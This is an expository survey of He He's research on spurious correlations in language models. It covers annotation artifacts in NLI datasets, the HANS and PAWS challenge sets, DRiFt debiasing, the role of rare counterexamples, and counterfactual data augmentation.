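# He He's research on spurious correlations and robustness in language models

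## What a spurious correlation is and how researchers test for one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label (the answer a model should give) that holds in the training data but not in general. He He, a computer scientist at New York University, illustrates it with six film reviews in her lecture slides *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022). The three favourable reviews all end in an exclamation mark ("Definitely worth the watch!") and the three unfavourable ones do not ("Boring as hell."). A model trained on them can learn to predict "positive" either when the review ends in "!" or when the writer recommends the film. Both rules fit all six reviews, so nothing in the training data favours the one the designers intended. But the first rule would wrongly predict "positive" for a review such as "Complete waste of two hours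 of my time!"

He He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at NYU. She joined the university after a doctorate at Maryland, a postdoctoral post at Stanford and a year at Amazon Web Services, according to her NYU profile, *He He*. Her work on spurious correlations began with *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), written with Sheng Zha and Haohan Wang. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Overcoming spurious correlations in natural language understanding*, she described the core question as how to build models that are "right for the right reasons".

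### Natural language inference and its datasets

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis sentence. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" because the second sentence must be true if the first is. The premise is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" because dogs that are running cannot be sitting.

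Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used these sentences to instruct the crowd workers who wrote their dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels, which produced 570,152 labelled pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. They valued the task because they thought the only hard problem a system must solve to succeed at it is working out what the sentences mean.

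### Cues that the crowd workers left behind

That view assumed that the label could be found only by comparing the two sentences. But the quickest way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, and many workers did so. Given a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Workers seem to have written many entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The instructions may also have influenced what workers wrote, since "animals" and "outdoors", which both appear in the sample answer for entailment,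 were typical of entailed hypotheses throughout SNLI.

To measure how much such cues give away, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without ever receiving a premise, it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives about 34% and 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a different classifier and got very similar figures for these two, 69% and 55%. They looked for the cause in single words, by computing for each word w and label l

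p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. A word for which this share is close to 1 for some label is a "give-away". The problem was not universal. On four of the ten datasets the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label, and the largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had written the hypotheses to order.

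A classifier of this kind proves that the cue exists in the data, but the 2018 evidence on whether models that read both sentences use it is more mixed. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their classifier labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it did not. One of the best models of the day scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap is large, but 72.7% is far above chance, so the model cannot have relied on hypothesis cues alone. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, changed the cue directly by adding "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, which inserts a "not" without changing the correct label. The accuracy of the strongest model they tested fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, where random guessing would score 33%. Adding "and true is true",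 which contains no negation, cut the same model's accuracy to 47.2%. So a good part of the first drop probably came from the odd ending, or from the lower share of words in common with the premise, and only the rest from "not".

### A definition of dataset bias

He and colleagues put the pattern into formal terms. Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from and Q the distribution of test examples, with p and q for the probabilities under each. They split the input x into two parts: biased features b(x), such as whether the writer chose the word "not", and true features g(x), such as what the two sentences mean. They assume that the two parts are independent of each other given the label y. The probability of an example in training is then

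p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

The first factor stays the same between training and test because meaning relates to the label in the same way everywhere. The last factor can also stay the same, since people may use "not" just as often. Dataset bias is a change in the middle factor, so that p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)). In the training data, "not" mostly comes with contradiction because of how crowd workers wrote. This may not be true of sentences from ordinary users, and a model that relies on the word will label "I love dogs" as contradicting "I don't love cats".

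The factorisation also explains why a model picks up the bias even when nothing is wrong with its training. For a given input, the probability of each label y under P is proportional to p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)). In the film example, every training review that ends in "!" is positive, so p(negative | "!") is zero, and no wording can raise the product for the negative label above zero. If 80% of those reviews were positive instead, the prediction would switch to negative only when the wording was more than four times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one. This calculation is correct for the training distribution, but it goes wrong on data where exclamation marks no longer predict the label in the same way.

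Because Q is unknown during training, no method can do well on it without some outside knowledge of b(x), so the 2019 paper's training algorithm, DRiFt, starts from biases that researchers have already identified. The clean split between b(x) and g(x) is also an idealisation. For example, "not" is a superficial cue but also part of a sentence's meaning, so deleting it from the data can destroy information a model needs. He and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the bias to the feature's relation to the label, not to the feature itself. He later argued that some spurious features are necessary for the right answer.

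### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside a random portion of the data they collected. Accuracy on this set is in-distribution accuracy, measured under P, where the biased features predict the label as well as they did in training. If every review in the collection that ends in "!" is positive, the punctuation rule and the recommendation rule both score 100%.

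Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, which showed that it had learned position. More pictures with the same arrangement would not have exposed this. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about large real-world datasets, whose systematic biases do not disappear as the datasets grow.

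Researchers use several related terms almost interchangeably, but each describes a different part of the problem. Crowd workers negate premises to save time when writing contradictions, and the resulting pattern in the data is an annotation artifact. The link it creates between "not" and contradiction is a spurious correlation. A model that predicts contradiction because of "not" has learned a shortcut, which is a rule inside the model rather than a pattern in the data. When users write "not" for other reasons, the difference between training and test data is a distribution shift. Spurious correlations can also arise without annotation artifacts. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, and image classifiers have failed to recognise them on beaches.

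Researchers in the field use the term more loosely than this. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), by Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, including He, defines spurious correlations as prediction rules that work for most examples but not in general, so the term covers both the correlation and the shortcut. In statistics, "spurious" has a causal sense. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. By that standard, "not" is a doubtful example, since adding it to a sentence often changes the label. At the other extreme, according to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), some researchers have treated every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Even "amazing"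 would then count as a spurious sign of a good review, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it.

### BERT and RoBERTa

The models in He's early studies learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in total, and trained the model to predict the hidden pieces from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the original. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training all of the model's parameters on labelled examples of one task, such as MNLI. Fine-tuning takes an hour or less on specialised hardware for any of the tasks in the BERT paper.

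*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but dropped the task of judging whether two passages were consecutive, and trained the model for longer on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. BERT and RoBERTa were the standard models of the period, though they are much smaller than current ones. Pretraining might teach a model how word order affects meaning, so that it relies less on a shortcut in the labelled data used in the second stage of training.

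### Challenge sets

Researchers test for a shortcut with a challenge set, a test set on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. The best-known one for NLI is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It mainly targets the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. The rule often works, as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". But it wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors", because it ignores word order, which determines who visited whom.

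Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"), so a model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

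HANS has 30,000 template-generated examples, and the overlap rule gives the wrong answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained three older kinds of model on MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on it. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was not, where chance is 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs with the subject and object swapped. The difficulty of the sentences does not seem to explain these results. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% correct, but they did about equally well on both kinds of answer (75% and 77%). The models' errors were almost all on the non-entailment examples, as they would be if the models used an overlap rule. BERT probably did not lack the necessary grammar either, since earlier tests had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects.

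Paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, has a similar weakness. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Two questions in QQP with identical words tend to be paraphrases, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019; Luheng He, not He He) found only about 1,000 such pairs in QQP, 80% of which were paraphrases. They built the challenge set PAWS by swapping words and by translating sentences into German and back, and had five people judge each pair. A typical pair is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERT fine-tuned on QQP classified over 90% of QQP pairs correctly, but only 33% of the PAWS pairs drawn from the same source. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases,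 so answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored almost as well.

One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same design. The researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every review that mentioned "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative, then tested the model on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

Both 2019 teams also added challenge-style examples to the training data. With 12,000 PAWS pairs added, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85% and its accuracy on QQP did not fall. With 30,000 HANS-like examples added to MNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS, although BERT still failed on some sentence types that the researchers had left out of the training data. Evidently, the models could learn to attend to word order when the data required it. McCoy and colleagues left open how many contradicting examples this takes.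 He and her co-authors took up that question in 2020.

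## Training against a known shortcut and learning from rare counterexamples

He He's 2019 method, DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"), changes how much the model learns from each training example, without adding challenge-style examples or otherwise changing the data.

### How DRiFt works

The first step is to train a biased model using only features that are insufficient to solve the task properly. He and colleagues tried three feature sets: the hypothesis alone, the words of both sentences without their order, and a hand-crafted list that included which words the sentences share, how large the overlap is and whether "not" occurs. The model with the hand-crafted features still classified 65.4% of MNLI examples correctly. Its features omit word order, which is needed to determine exactly what the sentences mean, so when it does well on an example, a shortcut is the likely reason.

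In the second step, the researchers freeze the biased model and train another model, the debiased one, on the full input. During this training they multiply the two models' predictions:

p_a(y | x) ∝ p_s(y | I(x)) · p_d(y | x)

Here I(x) stands for the insufficient features, p_s for the biased model's probabilities and p_d for the debiased model's. The combined probabilities p_a are rescaled to sum to 1. Training adjusts only the debiased model so that the combined prediction fits the label. At test time the researchers drop the biased model and use p_d alone.

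In He's factorisation, if the biased model captures p(y | b(x)), the debiased model only has to learn the factor that depends on meaning.

Under the usual training loss, the gradient that pushes up the debiased model's score for the true label y on a single example is 1 − p_a(y | x). Suppose there are three labels, and the debiased model currently gives the true one a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

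| Biased model's prediction | Combined probability of the true label | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3 each) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 for the true label, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 for a wrong label, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.14 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the products are 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the true label, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the wrong label that the biased model favours, and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for the third. The true label's share is 0.03/0.22, or 0.14. So an example that the shortcut already solves has almost no effect on the debiased model's training, while one that contradicts the shortcut has more than twice the effect it would have in ordinary training.

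Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed the same product at the same time in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), and each team credited the other.

### What DRiFt achieved

He and colleagues tested the method on HANS, which has three kinds of non-entailment examples. In the lexical overlap part, the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. In the subsequence part, it copies consecutive words from the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced"). In the constituent part, it copies a complete phrase or clause ("The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept"). The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI and its F1 score for non-entailment on each part of HANS. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the non-entailment pairs and is usually right when it predicts non-entailment.

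| Training method | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hand-crafted features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Deleting what the hand-crafted model solves | 51.7 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The HANS scores in the last row look competitive because the model answered "non-entailment" almost every time, and always giving that answer would score 66.7. Its F1 for entailment was 10 or lower on all three parts, while DRiFt with hand-crafted features kept entailment F1 above 71. Half the examples in each part are entailments, so the two F1 scores imply that the debiased BERT caught about 62%, 27% and 47% of the non-entailment pairs. That is a large improvement on almost none, but the model still followed the overlap rule on most non-entailment pairs in the subsequence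 part.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from removing the overlap shortcut. The hypothesis-only version uses no information about overlap, yet it scored highest on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Longer training may explain some of the gain, since He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for eight passes through the data with DRiFt but only four with the standard method, and He's next study found that longer fine-tuning alone raises accuracy on HANS. The two older models in the experiment also improved, but their MNLI accuracy dropped much more than BERT's. With hand-crafted features, it fell from 72.2% to 58.8% for one model and from 78.1% to 68.9% for the other.

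In a synthetic experiment, He and colleagues tested the limits of DRiFt by putting a label word in front of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and ...". In the training data, the word matched the correct label in a chosen share of examples and was random in the rest. In the test data, it was always random. At a share of 90%, standard training lost about 20% in accuracy, while DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model never lost more than about 5%. But if the word matches the label in every training example, the biased model predicts all of them perfectly, so the gradient is zero and the debiased model learns nothing. Standard training also fails, because nothing in the data separates the cue from the meaning. He and colleagues concluded that designers would then need more information, such as additional data.

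Clark and colleagues found a smaller benefit on HANS. The product raised BERT's overall accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, and giving less weight to the examples that the biased model solved did slightly better, at 69.2%. The factorisation assumes that the biased features and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and they also tested what happens when this assumption fails. In one of their synthetic datasets, a second cue indicated when the first was unreliable. The debiased model learned to cancel out the biased model's answer in those cases. On average, it assigned a probability of only 22.5% to the label that the first cue favoured, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%.

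To fix this, Clark and colleagues had the model learn, for each input, how much to rely on the biased model. Combined with a penalty that stops the model from ignoring the biased one entirely, this raised accuracy from 39% to about 52% on an image question-answering dataset where the common answers differ between training and test. The plain product reached only 40%. However, they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so the 52% is probably somewhat too high.

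### When nobody knows the shortcut

The main objection to these methods is that the designer must know the shortcut in advance. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, pointed out that finding one takes intuition and a separate analysis of every dataset. They avoided this analysis by training a copy of BERT on about 2,000 MNLI examples and using it as the biased model. They argued that a model has mostly picked up surface patterns after so little training. With this copy in the product of experts, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same as with a biased model built for word overlap (67.9%). Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%.

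This replaces knowledge of a particular shortcut with a general assumption that models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. If the task itself is easy, the method would discount the examples a model should learn from. Some assumption is unavoidable, though. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, a paper He co-wrote, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2024) proved that for any learning algorithm, there are tasks where a robust rule is 90% accurate in every setting, but the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than chance in another. They assumed that word order matters and trained the biased model on text with short runs of words shuffled. This raised accuracy on HANS from 63.6% to 66.7%, compared with 66.3% using explicit knowledge of the shortcuts.

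Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested invariant risk minimization in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. This method splits the training data into groups where the shortcut has different strengths and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. The method scored perfectly on a toy task where standard training scored 0%, but it added only about 2.5 points on SNLI examples that contradict the hypothesis cue, and it did worse than standard training on HANS.

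### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

In 2020, Tu and colleagues asked why pretrained models did better on challenge sets than models without pretraining. They fine-tuned models in the ordinary way, without debiasing, for up to 20 passes through the data. The table shows accuracy after training on MNLI (tested on MNLI and HANS) and after training on QQP (tested on QQP and PAWS).

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
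|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining, a larger model and more pretraining text all improved results on HANS. They made little difference on PAWS, where every model scored far below the roughly 70% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

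Tu and colleagues found that a model might learn to handle examples that contradict a shortcut from rare counterexamples in its fine-tuning data, rather than from the variety of text in pretraining. MNLI contains 727 non-entailment examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. That is more than McCoy and colleagues had counted, but still less than one example in 500. QQP contains 247 pairs that have identical words but are not paraphrases.

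To test this, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailment examples by word overlap and removed them from the top down. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of examples at random did not change accuracy, so having less data did not cause the drop. But 6.4% is many thousands of examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap must also have helped.

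The results for the separate parts of HANS fit the same explanation. Lexical overlap examples make up 85% of the 727 minority examples, and the models did best on that part of HANS. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the lexical overlap part, 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part.

Models seem to need more counterexamples for PAWS than QQP provides. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 21 words, compared with 9 for the templated sentences in HANS, and the two sentences in a PAWS pair often differ in one small detail, as in "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "rich" and "poor" exchanged. The number of counterexamples needed to overcome a shortcut therefore varies.

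Models also take longer to learn from minority examples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Its training loss on the minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. McCoy and colleagues had reported 53.8% accuracy for BERT-base on HANS, and longer fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the rise to 62.5%. The common practice of stopping once in-distribution accuracy levels off would have ended training too early in this case.

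Tu and colleagues then tried multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. Training BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% without lowering its accuracy on QQP. RoBERTa-base improved from 42.6% to 51.7%. On HANS, the same approach (with QQP, PAWS and SNLI as the additional data) raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa.

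The additional datasets might have helped by supplying counterexamples of their own. To find out, Tu and colleagues removed minority examples from one dataset at a time and trained BERT-base again:

| Examples removed before multi-task training | PAWS |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 minority examples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 minority examples from MNLI | 44.3 |
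| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0 |

Removing 228 of QQP's roughly 364,000 examples eliminated most of the gain. The minority examples in MNLI mattered little more than random ones. The additional data evidently helped BERT make better use of the counterexamples in the dataset it was tested on.

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining and multi-task learning help models generalise from rare counterexamples, but do not let them extrapolate to patterns with no counterexamples in the training data. This training does not require knowing the shortcut, so the objection to DRiFt does not apply. For the analysis, however, researchers had to know about word overlap to pick out the 727 examples and to build HANS.

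### Later tests and larger models

BERT-large has 340 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest openly available models that researchers have since tested for learned correlations. The 2020 scores are outdated, but the explanation for them may still hold.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, repeated the removal experiment on RoBERTa-large without choosing a shortcut first. They grouped MNLI examples that a trained model represented similarly, and counted an example as a minority example if its label was not the most common one in its group. With these examples removed, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. Removing as many examples at random left it at 55.7%. Putting back a fifth of the removed examples closed about half of the gap on minority examples in the test data, but putting back 70% did not close it completely.

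Reif and Schwartz also tried to recover the lost performance with self-debiasing and with a method that selects the most informative training examples. Neither added as much as two points, whereas the missing examples accounted for a loss of 21 points on MNLI and 42 on QQP. This agrees with the gradient calculation for DRiFt, which implies that giving more weight to counterexamples can do little when there are hardly any left.

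Larger models still have this problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied how much of the training data for Llama 3 models contained a spurious pattern. In one test of instruction following, the models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Raising the share of data with the pattern from 10% to 90% lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.4% to 38.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 37.4% to 35.8%. These differences are small and come from a single test, but they give no sign that size protects a model.

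*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned accidental correlations from it, such as leaving out the usual "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model overfitted most consistently, but scale did not make much difference.

Cues in the old datasets still affect current models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on NLI examples with the nouns deleted, which removes much of what a model would need to compare the two sentences. Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset of human-written examples that models got wrong. System size made no difference. The paper leaves open whether models that reason before answering avoid this pattern.

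Two recent results fit the 2020 conclusion less well. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers 124 spurious patterns in questions about images. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples for some of the patterns made models more robust to others they had not seen, but reduced overall performance. Counterexamples to one shortcut may therefore help against another, at least in models that handle images.

The other result suggests that counterexamples can be more useful when they are rarer. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), researchers trained very small models to predict whether the sum of a list of whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. None of the two-layer models learned the real rule when the shortcut was right for half of the training examples, but 77% did when it was right for 90%. The researchers think this happens because the models keep getting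 the remaining 10% wrong, so those examples keep producing large gradients. DRiFt deliberately creates a similar effect. Single-layer models showed the opposite trend and got stuck on the shortcut. Even 10% is about fifty times the share of fully overlapping counterexamples in MNLI.

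## Irrelevant features and features that are necessary but not sufficient

One remedy for a shortcut with few counterexamples is to have people write more of them. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked crowd workers to edit existing SNLI examples so that the label changed, altering as few words as possible. This counterfactually augmented data contains groups of nearly identical examples with different labels. A model trained on this data should learn that the edited words determine the label and that the rest does not.

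### Why the edits helped less than expected

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa-base models trained on three sets: 8,300 examples from this dataset, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. On MNLI, the model trained on augmented data did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On Naik and colleagues' negation stress test, it did worse than both, so adding the edited examples to the originals hurt performance on this test.

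Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained this with an example. A premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis now occurs once with each label, so a model that learns from this pair will rely only on the verb. It can't learn from the pair that changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false.

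Joshi and He formalized this with a linear model. Each example has robust and spurious features, much like the true and biased features in He's 2019 definition of dataset bias, and ordinary training gives weight to both. If the edits change all the robust features and leave the spurious ones alone, the spurious features no longer predict the label and the model gives them no weight, as intended. But if the edits change only some of the robust features, the unedited ones also stop predicting the label, and the model gives them no weight either. They proved that if the edited features carry a small enough part of the robust signal, the model makes larger errors at test time than it would with no edits.

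To check this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. After training on insertions, such as adding "tall" to "The man is digging the ground", the model scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples scored 69.3% on the same negation edits. Training on replaced phrases carried over better to other types, probably because that category is broad. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they added more types of edit without adding more examples. Adding only more examples did not help in the same way, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data.

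The edits also strengthened the existing biases. After editing, contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word, and entailments a larger share of the pairs with high word overlap. People evidently still used "not" when asked to edit a sentence. Training on the augmented data lowered accuracy on the negation stress test from 57.5% to 49.6%. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

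Joshi and He suggested using generative models to produce more varied edits. According to *COFFEQA*'s (2026) review of earlier work, researchers have since moved from human edits to trained editing models and then to prompted language models. Generating edits with a model does not guarantee variety, however. *SALAD* (2025), for example, uses a language model to turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa, but leaves out the neutral label.

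### Two ways a word can predict a label

The editing experiments do not settle whether negation should count as a spurious feature. Researchers list "not" among the spurious cues in NLI, but workers edit it because it changes the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argued that "spurious" had come to cover two kinds of feature that a model should treat differently.

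Suppose most reviews of *Titanic* in a dataset are favourable. The word "Titanic" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with another film's title would not change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" predicts a negative label, and removing it from "not good" reverses the opinion. A model should ignore "Titanic". It has to use "not", but it should not predict a negative label every time the word appears.

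The two words correlate with the label for different causal reasons. Something else influences both "Titanic" and the label. For instance, a search engine may return mostly favourable reviews of famous films, so the dataset links their titles to praise. The word "not" itself affects the label, in combination with the words around it. Both kinds of cause can be present at once. In NLI, for example, crowd workers' habits make the correlation between "not" and the label stronger than the word's meaning alone would.

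### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues measured the difference with two quantities from the literature on causality. For a feature x_i, a label y and the rest of the input (the context), they are:

PN = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, Y = y, context)

PS = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, Y ≠ y, context)

Y(X_i = x_i) is the label the example would have if someone set the feature to x_i. For an example that has both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. For an example that has neither the feature nor the label, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review would probably make it positive, so that sentence has a high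 PS.

A feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) both depend on the context. "Titanic" usually has no effect on the label, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. An irrelevant feature, such as a film title, has low PN and low PS, while a feature that is necessary but not sufficient, such as "not", has high PN and low PS.

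Word overlap is a less obvious case. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and change one word of an entailed hypothesis at a time:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor (original) | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

Three of the four changes alter the label. The label stays the same only when the new word means nearly the same as the old one, which is rare for a random replacement, so overlap has high PN. But overlap is not sufficient, because HANS contains thousands of pairs with complete overlap and no entailment. Joshi and colleagues also roughly estimated PN by having RoBERTa-large fill in replacement words and labelling 20 examples themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation.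 Twenty examples are enough to distinguish negation and overlap from punctuation, but not from each other.

### Removing the correlation or the feature

If the two kinds of feature differ in this way, debiasing should affect them differently. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large on MNLI. They created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses and making 90% of those examples neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap.

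A common remedy is to balance the data, for instance by discarding examples until every label is equally common with and without the feature. Joshi and colleagues trained models on a balanced set from one group and tested them on the other. Models did about equally well on hypotheses with and without "!!". But those trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially the entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. The researchers think high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada "stays in a cold place" requires knowledge of Canada's climate.

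The comparison is somewhat uneven because the two punctuation groups differ only in the "!!", whereas pairs with high and low overlap differ in many other ways. The result shows that balancing does not make a model equally accurate on both overlap groups, but it does not prove that the high PN of overlap is the reason. Balancing can still help with necessary features because it increases the share of rare combinations, such as double negation, in the training data. Tu and colleagues found the same benefit in minority examples.

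Another remedy is to remove the feature from the model's internal representation of the input. Joshi and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the classifier could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high overlap dropped sharply. Removing the punctuation feature lowered accuracy only slightly. But overlap was also harder to remove, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from deleting so many directions.

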